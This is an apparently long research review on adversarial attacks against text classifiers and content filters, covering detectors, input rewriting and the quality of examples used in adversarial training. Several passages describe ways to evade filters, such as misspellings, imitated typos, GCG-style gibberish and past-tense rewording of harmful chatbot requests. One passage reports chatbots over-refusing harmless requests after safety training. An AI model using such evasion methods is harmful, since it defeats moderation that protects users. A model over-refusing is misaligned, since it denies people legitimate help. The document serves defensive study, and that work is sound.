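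Misspelled posts are also much harder to separate from ordinary ones than GCG's gibberish. Chen and colleagues found that their crude attack, ROCKET, raised perplexity less than rival attacks did, although it added more grammar errors. They suspected this was because the language model had been trained on a lot of informal writing, such as tweets, that resembled ROCKET's texts.

ROCKET's padding may be another reason. Perplexity averages over all the words in a text, so a few strange spellings raise it only slightly when there are many ordinary words. The filter that scores each stretch of text separately was designed for this problem, but Chen and colleagues' result doesn't show how well it would work against ROCKET.

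### Testing how the classifier reacts

Other detectors look at how the victim model processes a text. Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, start by ranking the words by their influence on the model's prediction. They hide the top 20 one at a time and measure how much the model's internal representation of the text moves. If *e(T)* is the embedding of the full text and *e(T₋ₖ)* is the embedding with word *k* hidden, the sensitivity to that word is

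$$s_k = 1 - \cos\big(e(T),\, e(T_{-k})\big)$$

A small neural network, trained on labeled examples, then classifies the text as adversarial or not from the pattern of these scores. On average, hiding a word moved the embeddings of adversarial texts about 1.9 times as far as those of unaltered texts.

Tuck and Verma report over 85% detection accuracy, which is true of the average across their 18 combinations of dataset, attack and model (about 88%) but not of every attack. DeepWordBug, the crude attack, was the easiest to catch, with accuracy of 90% to 97%, compared with 86% to 92% for TextFooler and 76% to 87% for BERT-Attack.

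The detector can also fail on types of attack it wasn't trained on. When Tuck and Verma trained it on DeepWordBug and tested it on BERT-Attack, its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.94 to 0.65. A detector that labelled every text an attack would score 0.67 if half the texts were attacks. Training only on crude changes could therefore leave a detector useless against an attacker who switches to fluent word swaps.

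With other detectors, the ranking of attacks reverses. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection*, hide each word in turn and have a language model suggest three replacements. The victim model classifies all the resulting texts, and the score is the share that keep the label it gave the full text:

$$S = \frac{\text{number of refilled texts with the same label}}{\text{number of refilled texts}}$$

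*S* is usually close to 1 for an ordinary text, because few reviews or news stories depend on a single word. Adversarial texts score lower. On news items and long film reviews, this method caught TextFooler more accurately than DeepWordBug for all four victim models. When the victim was BERT classifying news items, for example, the method's accuracy was 98.3% for TextFooler and 93.8% for DeepWordBug.

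The paper's explanation is that TextFooler's careful replacements leave a text near the victim's decision boundary, where replacing one more word can easily undo the attack. If that is right, making the smallest change that works itself leaves a trace that a spelling checker or a human reader would miss.

*Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* (Colombo, Picot and colleagues, 2023) offers further evidence with a detector called LAROUSSE. It compares the victim model's internal representation of a text with those of training texts that have the label the model predicted for it. LAROUSSE draws thousands of random boundaries through the space of representations, calculates the share of these training texts on the same side of each boundary as the new text, and averages the shares. It flags texts with a low average, which are those far from the others. LAROUSSE needs no adversarial examples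 for training.

Colombo and colleagues compared LAROUSSE with a perplexity filter based on GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI. They set each detector to catch 90% of the attacks and measured how many unaltered texts it wrongly flagged. The table shows averages over three datasets for attacks on BERT.

| Attack | What it changes | False alarms, perplexity | False alarms, LAROUSSE |
|---|---|---|---|
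| DeepWordBug | letters | 39% | 49% |
| Pruthi (imitates typing mistakes) | letters | 74% | 69% |
| TextFooler | words | 49% | 18% |
| BAE | words | 73% | 23% |
| TFAdjusted | words | 70% | 8% |

The perplexity detector was better at catching DeepWordBug, a crude attack, than TextFooler, as one would expect. But imitated typing mistakes were the hardest for both detectors to catch. LAROUSSE had the fewest false alarms with TFAdjusted, a version of TextFooler with stricter similarity thresholds and, by the field's usual standards, the highest-quality attack in the table.

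In Colombo and colleagues' figures for BERT, character-level attacks were harder for their detector, LAROUSSE, to catch than word-level ones, although they write the opposite. Averaged over the nine attacks they tested, LAROUSSE wrongly flagged about 50% of unaltered texts when set to catch the character-level attacks and about 31% when set to catch the word-level ones.

All three detectors were tested on attacks that targeted only the classifier. An attacker who can also query the detector could keep searching for a text that fools both. Colombo and colleagues left attacks on LAROUSSE to future work, so their results show how well it catches attackers who don't know about it.

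Crude attacks can also look stronger than they are when the defence is unsuited to stopping them. Chen and colleagues tested their attacks against a defence that replaces rare words with more common synonyms, and found that DeepWordBug and ROCKET did better than the word-level attacks. But this defence can do little about a misspelled word, which usually has no synonyms to look up.

### Rewriting the text first

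A platform can also try to undo the changes without deciding whether anyone made them. Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, trained a language model called T5 to rewrite each text before the classifier reads it. They ran TextFooler on the training data and saved every intermediate version. The rewriter learned to turn each of these back into the original and to leave unaltered texts as they were:

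$$T(\hat{x}_i) = x \quad \text{for every altered version } \hat{x}_i, \qquad T(x) = x$$

This relies on the rewriter having learned what typical alterations look like. Unlike a spelling corrector, it can replace a word that is odd but correctly spelled. The next table shows the share of attacks that failed against BERT, without and with the rewriter.

| Attack | Film-review sentences | News items |
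|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 4.8% → 24.0% | 18.2% → 73.0% |
| PWWS | 13.4% → 22.9% | 43.2% → 63.9% |
| TextBugger | 31.3% → 40.5% | 47.7% → 63.9% |
| DeepWordBug | 18.6% → 25.3% | 38.9% → 49.7% |
| BAE | 33.9% → 34.2% | 84.8% → 87.3% |

Rewriting helped against every attack, but about three-quarters of TextFooler's attacks on the film-review sentences still succeeded. The attacks could make unlimited queries, which made this a tougher test than the tests of the detectors. Rewriting reduced accuracy on ordinary texts only slightly, from 92.4% to 92.0% on the film-review sentences and from 94.9% to 94.7% on the news items.

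Gupta and colleagues' rewriter undid TextFooler's word swaps much more often than DeepWordBug's misspellings. But they had trained it only on TextFooler, so this doesn't show that misspellings are harder to undo. A rewriter trained on both attacks might undo both equally well.

Larger rewriters worked better. On the film-review sentences, an average of about 20% of attacks failed without a rewriter, 21.9% with a rewriter of 60 million parameters, and 45.9% with one of 3 billion. Even the largest is small by 2026 standards, and a current model might well do better.

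The drawback is the extra computation. Classifying a text with the standard rewriter, which has 220 million parameters, took 95 milliseconds, compared with 22 for a defence that retrains the classifier instead. At 95 milliseconds per text, one machine would need about 26 hours to classify a million posts one at a time.

### A million posts

About half of the texts in the detectors' test sets were attacks, which is as unrealistic here as it was in the survey of human readers. Suppose that a platform receives a million posts, of which 1,000 are attacks, and that a detector catches 85% of the attacks and flags 5% of the honest posts. It raises 850 correct alarms and 49,950 false ones:

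$$\frac{850}{850 + 49{,}950} \approx 1.7\%$$

Fewer than 2% of the alarms are correct. For half of them to be correct, the detector could flag at most 850 of the 999,000 honest posts, or fewer than one in a thousand.

The assumed false-alarm rate of 5% is fairly optimistic. If a detector is 85% accurate on a balanced test set and makes both kinds of error equally often, it flags 15% of honest texts, which would mean about 150,000 false alarms in this example. For the same reason, *SoK* (2025), a review of tools that guard chatbots against jailbreaks, measures both the share of harmless queries that a tool blocks and the share of attacks it misses.

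Dyrmishi and colleagues report that the proofreading check filtered out 87.4% of attacks, but they don't report how many unaltered texts it filtered out. That figure could be high on social media, where honest users mistype words, stretch them for emphasis, write in dialect and invent slang, and many write in a second language. A check that treats every unknown word as tampering would flag a large share of their posts.

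A stricter detector also can't easily separate an attacker's typo from an accidental one, because the two may be identical. That is probably why imitated typing mistakes did so well against both detectors in Colombo and colleagues' test. Copying ordinary people's mistakes helps the attacker there by making the text natural in a way that has nothing to do with good grammar or fluency.

### When can a platform afford these checks?

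The answer depends mostly on what the platform does with flagged posts. If it deletes them all, it removes 49,950 honest posts to stop 850 attacks. If it sends them to a slower, more accurate classifier instead, that classifier has to check only about 5% of all posts.

Suppose the second classifier blocks 90% of the attacks it receives and 1% of the honest posts. It would block 765 attacks and about 500 honest posts, so roughly 60% of the blocked posts would be attacks. These rates are invented, but they show how a detector far too unreliable to delete posts can still be useful for choosing which ones to examine.

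Normalisation and rewriting can affect users even less, because the filter checks the cleaned copy while the platform publishes the original post. A typo then does no harm unless the cleaned copy looks abusive. A large language model used as the filter may need less cleaning, since GPT-4o-mini already recognised most of the respelled misinformation in Fillies and colleagues' experiment.

Detectors are also more useful where attacks are common. If 100,000 of the million posts were attacks, the same detector would raise 85,000 correct alarms and 45,000 false ones, so about 65% of its alarms would be correct. A platform might see this share of attacks among new accounts during a spam campaign.

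A filter can also use a strict threshold without blocking much legitimate text when that text rarely looks like the attack. GCG's gibberish is the best example, because its perplexity was far higher than that of the unaltered requests. But chatbot users may paste in code, tables or text in a language that the filter's model handles badly, and a threshold that blocks no ordinary English requests could still block some of these inputs.

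## Why might poor examples harm adversarial training?

Someone training a classifier on adversarial examples alters a labeled text and gives the new version the old label, usually without asking anyone whether it still fits. Keeping the new version close to the original helps keep that label correct. Closeness doesn't serve this purpose in an attack on a filter, which never receives the original.

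Chen and colleagues argued for small perturbations in adversarial training in two sentences and did not test the argument. They later called synonym-based examples very useful for training "if crafted properly", without explaining what that would involve.

Dia, Barshan and Babanezhad (2019) argued in *Semantics Preserving Adversarial Attacks* that adversarial training suffers when the altered inputs differ in kind from ordinary ones, and that examples which keep their meaning would make models more robust and better at handling new data. They offered this as a reason to develop a new attack, not as a finding about training.

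### Wrong labels

In one of Morris and colleagues' examples, TextFooler changed "a riveting ride" to "a baffling ride" in a positive film review. If the trainer keeps the label "positive", the model learns that "baffling" is praise. Such errors are probably common, since people in Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey gave the original label to altered reviews much less often than to unaltered ones.

The damage depends on how the errors are spread. Most classifiers learn by minimizing cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the model gives less probability to the label in the training data. Take a group of positive reviews so alike that the model gives them all the same probability *p* of being positive. If a share η of them carries the wrong label, the average loss is

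$$L(p) = -(1-\eta)\log p - \eta \log(1-p)$$

This is smallest at *p* = 1 − η. With 20% of the labels wrong, the model does best by predicting "positive" with 80% confidence. Its confidence is too low, but its decision is correct as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong.

When there are more than two labels, the correct one only has to remain the most common. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) tested this on handwritten digits with 20 noisy labels for every clean one. Networks performed about as well when the noise favored particular wrong digits as when it was evenly spread. They failed only when the most common wrong label became about as frequent as the correct one.

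An attack's errors are likely to be concentrated because it draws on the same list of substitutes each time. If the list offers a synonym for the wrong sense of a word, the same bad swap can turn up in many texts. If a trainer adds 1,000 altered copies to a set of 10,000 reviews, and 150 of the copies have the wrong label, those 150 make up 1.4% of the whole set.

- **Scattered errors:** if the 150 are spread evenly over all kinds of review, the model's confidence falls to about 98.6%, and no decision changes.
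- **Concentrated errors:** if all 150 replace "riveting" with "baffling", and only 100 genuine reviews contain "baffling", all of them negative, then 150 of the 250 texts with that word (60%) have the label "positive". A model that judged by that word alone would now call a bad review good.

A real model also uses the other words. In a long review they would usually outweigh "baffling", but a one-sentence review may contain no other evidence. If this argument is right, poor examples should do the most harm when texts are short and the label depends on a word or two. They should do little harm when the task is to classify news by topic, because a few wrong words rarely change the topic.

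Selecting only successful attacks makes the problem worse. Suppose 10% of the altered versions an attack tries change the correct label. The model correctly changes its answer on 90% of those and mistakenly changes it on 20% of the others. A third of the "successful" examples then have the wrong label, compared with a tenth of all candidates. Training on these mislabeled examples would penalize the model for correct answers.

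Even scattered errors may do more harm than the formula implies, because a large network can memorize individual wrong labels instead of averaging over similar texts. In the image experiments of *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020), more label noise sharply raised the error on adversarial inputs but raised the error on ordinary inputs much more slowly. A test on ordinary inputs could therefore miss much of the damage. Stopping training early reduced the memorization.

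A label can also be too confident without being wrong. If a word swap makes a review ambiguous, so that only 60% of readers would call it positive, adversarial training still labels it 100% positive. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) attributes robust overfitting to such mismatches. In robust overfitting, robust accuracy on new data gets worse as training goes on. The paper's remedy replaces each fixed label with corrected probabilities from the model, which deals with poor examples without making them closer to the originals.

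Hauser and colleagues considered nearly all the word-swap attacks they studied invalid, but found that training on similar data prevented many of them. An attack counts as prevented whenever the model keeps its original answer, even if the meaning has changed and the answer should have changed too, so a model can improve its score by learning to ignore words that matter. The result is therefore compatible with the argument that poor examples can harm training.

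### Learning to ignore too much

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied this failure in images. An ordinary adversarial example exploits excessive sensitivity by changing the model's answer but not the correct one. The opposite kind exploits excessive invariance, so the model keeps its answer even though the correct one has changed.

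They showed that the two failures are linked through the measure of closeness. Write *O(x)* for the label that people would give *x*. A distance *d* is aligned with people's judgment if texts with the same label are always closer together than texts with different labels:

$$O(x_1) = O(x) \neq O(x_2) \;\Rightarrow\; d(x, x_1) < d(x, x_2)$$

The usual text measures fail this test. The Universal Sentence Encoder, for instance, rates "This movie is so good" as slightly closer to "This movie is so bad" than to "This movie is so tasty". A threshold that lets the "tasty" sentence into the training set therefore also lets in the "bad" one, labelled "positive". A stricter threshold can keep both out, but the model may then remain vulnerable to "tasty".

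Better encoders reduce the misalignment, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that building a perfectly aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task. Anyone who had such a distance could correctly label any new text by finding the closest labeled example.

They then altered images of handwritten digits, trying to make people read them as different digits, and tested models on the results. One model came with a mathematical proof that it would classify at least 87% of test images correctly under any attack that changed no pixel by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. On 100 images that a program had altered within this limit, the model's labels matched people's 63% of the time. On 50 that a researcher had altered by hand, they matched 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it treated the original label as correct even when people no longer saw that digit.

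An undefended network did better. When the program's changes led people to relabel an image, the network agreed with the new label 51% of the time, compared with 8% to 27% for five defended models. These are worst cases, since the images were designed to exploit the invariance, and a change of 0.4 to a pixel is large. But they show that a defense can make a model worse in a way that the usual tests don't detect. Clean accuracy stays high because ordinary test sets seldom contain nearly identical inputs with different labels.

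For text, the main evidence comes from *Balanced Adversarial Training* by Hannah Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) (not the Chen behind Advbench). They used two tasks, deciding whether one sentence follows from another and deciding whether two questions ask the same thing. A synonym attack succeeds if the model changes its answer. Their antonym attack replaces one word with its opposite and succeeds if the model keeps its answer. For example, a model might still treat two questions as duplicates after "difference" in one of them becomes "sameness".

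They compared normal training with two existing defenses. SAFER randomly replaces words with near-synonyms throughout training, without checking whether the changes fool the model. A2T is standard adversarial training that searches for synonym swaps that do fool the model. The table shows attack success rates against BERT, so lower is better.

| Training | Inference: synonyms | Inference: antonyms | Questions: synonyms | Questions: antonyms |
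|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36.6% | 57.5% | 21.2% | 44.9% |
| A2T | 21.7% | 56.5% | 14.7% | 36.3% |
| SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% | 4.8% | 50.1% |
| Balanced | 25.7% | 34.3% | 15.7% | 16.2% |

SAFER gave the best protection against synonym attacks but made the model more vulnerable to antonym attacks. The effect was larger on the inference task for RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained relative of BERT, where the success rate of antonym attacks rose from 55.9% to 67.2%. BERT's accuracy on unaltered inputs stayed within a quarter of a percentage point of its accuracy under normal training on both tasks, so measuring that accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

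A2T mostly didn't have this effect. It left the success rate of antonym attacks almost unchanged on the inference task. On the question task, it lowered the rate for BERT and raised it by about two points for RoBERTa. The evidence for the trade-off is therefore strong for SAFER but weak for adversarial training as most people practice it. SAFER's effect also depended on the type of change. When Chen, Ji and Evans added or removed negations instead of swapping in antonyms, SAFER made the model more vulnerable on the question task but not significantly so on the inference task.

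Nobody checked every antonym swap by hand, and some don't change the correct answer. The absolute success rates for antonyms are therefore probably too high, though the comparison between training methods is less affected.

The last row of the table is their own method. It uses synonym and antonym versions of each text together, and adds a term to the loss:

$$L_{\text{balance}} = \max\big(0,\; d(x, x_{\text{syn}}) - d(x, x_{\text{ant}}) + m\big)$$

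Here *d* is the distance between the model's internal representations of two texts. The term is zero once the antonym version is farther from the original than the synonym version by at least a margin *m*. The method made antonym attacks succeed far less often than they did under normal training, but it protected less well against synonym attacks than SAFER did.

The remedy was not a stricter similarity threshold, and the experiment can't show whether low-quality examples caused SAFER's harm. Bad synonyms in its training data could have caused it, in which case better ones would help. Good synonyms could also have caused it, if the model learned from thousands of harmless swaps that single words rarely matter. In that case, training with perfect paraphrases would still require some examples in which a small change does alter the answer.

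Newer language models can also be too invariant. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) tested six leading models on programming tasks. Changing one word could reverse a task's meaning, yet fewer than half of the models adapted. The study did not trace this to adversarial training, and models can become too invariant in other ways.

The closest parallel in chatbots is over-refusal. A model trained to refuse harmful requests however an attacker words them may also start refusing harmless requests that look similar. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes this to harmless cues that the model learns to associate with refusal during training. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026), a version of Meta's Llama 3 answered 66% of the requests in a helpfulness test before adversarial training and 44% to 46% afterward, depending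 on which of four kinds of training was used.

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a remedy similar to the balanced method above. Its training data include harmless prompts that resemble attacks, paired with helpful answers, so that the model has to learn to tell them from real attacks.

### Text unlike anything the model will meet

An altered text can be a poor training example even when its label is correct. For example, Morris and colleagues found altered texts with a stray "a" or "an" before plural nouns. A model that learns to handle this error may have less capacity left for sentences that people actually write.

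Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) tested the idea on images in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. They assumed that real images occupy a small region of all possible images, which they called the data manifold. For instance, pictures of handwritten letters have a plain background, so a picture with faint background speckles lies off the manifold. They found that ordinary adversarial examples also lie off the manifold. They also made adversarial examples that stayed on it by changing features such as the slant or thickness of a letter.

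Training with adversarial examples on the manifold improved accuracy on ordinary images, especially when there were few training images. That makes sense, because a mistake on a realistic image is one the model could make in normal use. Training with ordinary adversarial examples made learning harder. On one dataset, the model matched the accuracy of normal training, but only with about 1.5 to 2 times as much data.

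If the same holds for text, natural adversarial examples with correct labels should raise clean accuracy, while unnatural ones should lower it unless the training set is large. The analogy is loose because nobody can define the boundary of natural language as precisely as Stutz and colleagues could for computer-generated letters.

A recent result on language models fits the prediction. These models read text in chunks called tokens, and software always splits a given text the same way. An attacker who controls the splitting can feed in the same text split in a way that didn't appear in training. In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, Wolf and Kudriashov (2026) trained models to respond consistently to such inputs. The models resisted the attack better but lost some accuracy on benchmarks. Wolf and Kudriashov also proved that splitting only the prompt differently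 doesn't change the ideal model, so the loss probably came from the limits of real training, as in Stutz and colleagues' experiment.

Whether an example is odd depends on where the classifier will be used. "Herat" for "heart" would be strange in a newspaper but ordinary on social media. If attackers send misspelled insults to a filter, leaving such insults out of training also creates a mismatch between the training data and the text the filter has to handle.

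### The case for crude examples

Noise can also help a model to learn. Random changes make particular training texts harder to memorize, so the model learns patterns that hold more widely. Stutz and colleagues suspected that ordinary adversarial examples had this effect on their simplest dataset.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) found stronger evidence in text. They studied models that score texts: retrievers, which find passages for a search engine; rerankers, which sort those passages; and reward models, which rate chatbot answers. Some training used crude edits, such as deleting letters or duplicating words, and some used paraphrases written by a language model. The table shows the average number of edits an attack needed after training.

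| Model | Attack | No adversarial training | Trained on crude edits | Trained on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | crude edits | 63 | 161 | 62 |
| Retriever | fluent word swaps | 34 | 39 | 34 |
| Reranker | crude edits | 122 | 270 | 114 |
| Reranker | fluent word swaps | 88 | 115 | 88 |
| Reward model | crude edits | 98 | 256 | 128 |
| Reward model | fluent word swaps | 49 | 71 | 61 |

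Training on crude edits protected models better than training on paraphrases in every row, even against fluent attacks. It also slightly reduced the models' loss on unaltered texts, but Tamber and colleagues had chosen the training strength that minimized this loss. The result therefore shows only that some amount of training on crude edits is harmless, and a larger amount might still do harm.

The comparison isn't purely about quality either. The paraphrase training told the model to give both versions the same score. The crude training used a weaker rule, which penalized the model only if the altered text *x′* scored higher than the original *x*:

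$$L_{\text{crude}} = \max\big(0,\; s(x') - s(x)\big)^2$$

Deleting a word may make a good answer worse, and this rule allows the score to fall, so it avoids most of the wrong-label problem without requiring the edits to preserve meaning. The problem is harder to avoid with a classifier that must label each text positive or negative.

Coverage of likely attacks may matter more than polish. Hu and colleagues noted that chatbots trained to resist elaborate attacks often still failed when someone simply put a harmful request in the past tense. They generated many varied prompts for training and compared the 16 per topic that were best at getting harmful answers with the 16 that were worst. Against their strongest attack, the model trained on the best prompts resisted 78% of the time and the one trained on the worst 39%, with both equally willing to answer harmless requests. They selected the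 prompts for their effect on a model, and whether a reader would find them suspicious played no part. (Both models also trained on small changes to the numerical representation of each prompt.)

None of the arguments for quality requires imperceptible changes. The wrong-label argument requires only that the label still fit the altered text, and it usually does after an obvious typo. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) reports that a rule against edits that turn one English word into another was especially useful when training the text half of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Changing "cat" to "car", for example, makes the caption describe a different picture. The rule blocks that edit but allows "czt", which is easier to notice.

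Even Zhang and colleagues, who accepted visible errors in training examples, wanted alterations to leave the correct answer unchanged. In the formula for adversarial training, the set of permitted alterations of a text *x* with label *y* would then be

$$S(x) = \{x' : O(x') = y \ \text{ and the classifier could plausibly receive } x'\}$$

Trainers use similarity thresholds because they can't ask people for *O(x′)* millions of times. A strict threshold removes many wrong labels but also some valid examples, which leaves fewer to train on. With Morris and colleagues' stricter version of TextFooler, a trainer would get about 139 examples instead of 850 from 1,000 correctly classified long film reviews.

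## What happens when the quality of the training examples is varied?

A clean test would train two copies of the same model on sets of adversarial examples that differ only in quality, then attack both copies in the same ways. The closest experiments all change something else too, such as the number of examples or the type of alteration.

### A few strict examples or many loose ones

Morris and colleagues trained BERT on 9,595 short film reviews with adversarial examples added. TextFooler, with its usual loose thresholds, produced 7,382 examples from these reviews, while their stricter version, TFAdjusted, produced 825. The researchers trained five models on each enlarged set and five on the original reviews alone.

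Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell slightly with the loose examples and rose slightly with the strict ones. That fits the view that wrong labels and odd wording reduce accuracy. But the loose examples made up 43% of their training set and the strict ones only 8% of theirs, so the amount of altered text could explain the difference as well as its quality.

Neither set made the models significantly more robust to either attack. This contradicts the gains that Jin and colleagues reported from training on TextFooler's examples. Morris and colleagues suggested that Jin and colleagues might have trained only one model on each dataset and seen an improvement by chance. In their own experiment, robustness varied considerably between models that differed only in their random starting point, so a gap of a few points between two single models is weak evidence that the training helped.

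### Filtering toxic adversarial examples

Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2024) make the most direct comparison in *TaeBench*, because they kept the number of examples equal. They ran 25 attack variants, some altering characters and some swapping words, on toxic Wikipedia comments and tweets. This produced 936,742 texts that fooled a toxicity classifier. They filtered these in four steps and had people judge a sample of 200 texts at each stage. A text counted as natural if a person could plausibly have written it, even if it contained internet slang.

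| After this step | Texts left | Judged toxic | Judged natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 936,742 | 88.5% | 79.6% |
| Removing duplicates | 475,248 | 88.8% | 81.6% |
| Grammar check | 425,048 | 88.7% | 80.9% |
| Naturalness classifier | 401,782 | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Toxicity check by two models | 264,672 | 94.2% | 86.0% |

The grammar check discarded 50,000 texts without a visible improvement in either rating. The toxicity check improved validity the most, but it was wasteful because, if the samples are representative, about three-quarters of the 137,000 texts it removed were actually toxic.

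Zhu and colleagues then trained two classifiers: DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and Detoxify, an open-source toxicity detector. They trained each on 1.48 million Wikipedia comments and about 198,000 adversarial examples, using either filtered examples or a random sample of the unfiltered ones. In the table, "missed" is the share of toxic adversarial texts that the classifier labeled harmless. "False alarms" is the share of harmless texts that it labeled toxic, among those altered to cause that error.

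| Examples added to training | DistilBERT: missed | DistilBERT: false alarms | Detoxify: missed | Detoxify: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 56% | 54.3% | 2% |
| Unfiltered toxic | 16.6% | 76% | 22.9% | 24% |
| Filtered toxic | 14.6% | 75% | 23.3% | 23% |
| Filtered toxic, plus a few harmless | 12.7% | 66% | 22.8% | 21% |
| Filtered toxic, plus equal harmless | 16.3% | 53% | 22.9% | 4% |

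Adversarial training helped a great deal, but filtering the examples added almost nothing. With filtered examples, DistilBERT's miss rate was two percentage points lower, while Detoxify's was slightly higher. Zhu and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs, and Morris and colleagues' experience suggests that the variation could be larger than two points.

The test also favored the filtered examples, because the toxic test texts had passed through the same filters and so resembled the filtered training set more than the unfiltered one. Even with this advantage, filtering made little difference.

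One reason may be that the two training sets were not very different. Judging by the human ratings, about 23,000 of the unfiltered examples and 11,500 of the filtered ones had wrong labels, or 1.4% and 0.7% of a training set of nearly 1.7 million texts. Wrong labels at those rates should do little harm unless they are concentrated on particular words. The experiment therefore shows that halving an already low rate of wrong labels has a small effect, but a training set with many more wrong labels could still do real damage.

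Filtering did help slightly on ordinary comments. DistilBERT's F1 score was 81.4 without adversarial examples, 79.2 with unfiltered ones and 80.4 with filtered ones. For Detoxify, the scores were 84.0, 82.6 and 82.8.

The false alarms were a bigger problem than the quality of the examples. All 198,000 added texts were labeled "toxic", so a classifier could lower its loss by treating signs of alteration as signs of toxicity. That shortcut would also improve its score on the toxic test texts. Filtering can't prevent it, because the classifier still learns to associate alteration with toxicity from valid toxic examples.

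Harmless adversarial examples helped much more. Zhu and colleagues had only about 1,500 of these for training, and adding them once made a modest difference. When they repeated them until they balanced the toxic ones, Detoxify's false alarms fell from 21% to 4%. (Its false-alarm rates are all multiples of 1/126, and the smaller of the two harmless test sets had 126 texts. The gap between unfiltered and filtered training is probably a single text.)

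### Typos or synonym swaps

Dyrmishi and colleagues compared two kinds of example that differ much more, to find out whether unrealistic adversarial examples that are quick to generate could protect a model against realistic ones. For text, the unrealistic examples were DeepWordBug's misspellings and the realistic ones were TextFooler's synonym swaps. A misspelled example took 0.15 seconds to generate, compared with 0.7 seconds for a TextFooler example.

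DistilBERT was trained for one pass on ordinary text, then for four passes on adversarial examples. The table shows its accuracy on adversarial texts from TextFooler and from PWWS, a synonym attack not used in its training.

| Dataset | Test attack | Ordinary training | Trained on typos | Trained on synonym swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | TextFooler | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Short film reviews | PWWS | 12.2% | 19.6% | 27.5% |
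| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Offensive tweets | PWWS | 18.5% | 28.0% | 45.0% |
| News items | TextFooler | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| News items | PWWS | 32.4% | 39.9% | 45.7% |

Training on typos always helped, but training on synonym swaps helped more, even when the typo training was extended to 20 passes with four times as many examples.

Training with synonym swaps gave better protection but lowered accuracy on unaltered short film reviews from 83.7% to 80.5%, while training with typos barely changed it. A bad swap is most likely to reverse the label in this dataset. On offensive tweets, both kinds of training reduced accuracy, with typos reducing it slightly more.

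Dyrmishi and colleagues looked at DistilBERT's internal representations of the texts to explain the gap. The two attacks moved a text's representation in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.89 for film reviews and 0.92 for tweets. But the misspelled texts clustered in a few places, while TextFooler's were more spread out. The researchers measured the spread by adding up each example's distance from the center of its group, and TextFooler's score was 72% higher for positive film reviews. This sum also grows with the number of examples, so TextFooler's score could be higher partly because more of its attacks succeeded.

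A simpler explanation for the whole result is that the training that worked best used synonym swaps, as did both test attacks. A model trained on synonym swaps should do better against them, whether or not the swaps are good. Dyrmishi and colleagues did not attack their models with typos, so we can't tell from their table whether the result is due to the quality of the training examples or their similarity to the test attacks.

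Calling TextFooler "realistic" also assumes that it achieves its aim, but people in human studies rejected most of its swaps. Its examples worked better than the typos here even though many probably had the wrong label.

### Quality or match?

Training on typos can be quite effective against typos, though it helps much less against word swaps. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, added examples from DeepWordBug, which creates typos, to a set of short film reviews and trained DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, on the result. Its accuracy rose from 20.1% to 37.4% under DeepWordBug, but by only 3 to 6 percentage points under three word-swap attacks. This gives part of the missing comparison, since Dyrmishi and colleagues' tests could not reveal the benefit against typos.

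*Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) makes a fuller comparison. It introduces A2T, a word-level attack fast enough to make it practical to generate new examples before each pass through the training data. One version replaces words with near-synonyms from the same kind of word embeddings as TextFooler, while the other, A2T-MLM, uses words that BERT suggests for the context. The versions are otherwise the same, so comparing them isolates the effect of the source of replacement words.

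Yoo and Qi considered the near-synonyms to be the higher-quality examples. They did not have people check this, but Hauser and colleagues' ratings support it. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against BERT after each kind of training.

| Training | Long film reviews: near-synonym attack | Long film reviews: BERT-suggestion attack | Inference: near-synonym attack | Inference: BERT-suggestion attack |
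|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 42.9% | 76.6% | 53.3% | 77.9% |
| Near-synonyms | 12.7% | 61.7% | 15.6% | 76.7% |
| BERT's suggestions | 34.5% | 48.3% | 47.2% | 37.1% |

In all eight combinations of model and dataset that Yoo and Qi tested, each kind of training worked best against the attack that produced its training examples. On the inference task, training on near-synonyms gave almost no protection against substitutions suggested by BERT. If quality mattered most, training on near-synonyms should have worked best against every attack.

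The experiments also included four attacks from other researchers: BAE, TextFooler, PWWS and PSO. BAE gets its words from BERT, and the model trained on BERT's suggestions resisted it better than the model trained on near-synonyms in seven of eight cases. Against the other three attacks, near-synonym training did better in 12 cases, training on BERT's suggestions did better in 11, and they tied in one. Many of the gains over normal training were tiny. On short film reviews, for example, near-synonym training reduced TextFooler's success rate against BERT from 91.6% to 90.6%.

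Quality affected accuracy on ordinary text more clearly. Training on near-synonyms improved accuracy in six of the eight cases, while training on BERT's suggestions reduced it in all eight. The largest losses were on the inference task, where wrong labels should do the most harm. BERT's accuracy on that task fell from 90.3% to 87.9%, and the accuracy of RoBERTa, a related model, fell from 91.6% to 88.6%.

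Wrong labels also affect the robustness results, because an attack counts as a success even when the model was right to change its answer. Yoo and Qi suspected that this was why RoBERTa, the stronger model, appeared more vulnerable than BERT to the BERT-suggestion attack. By the same reasoning, some of the drop from 77.9% to 37.1% could be because the model learned to ignore changes in meaning.

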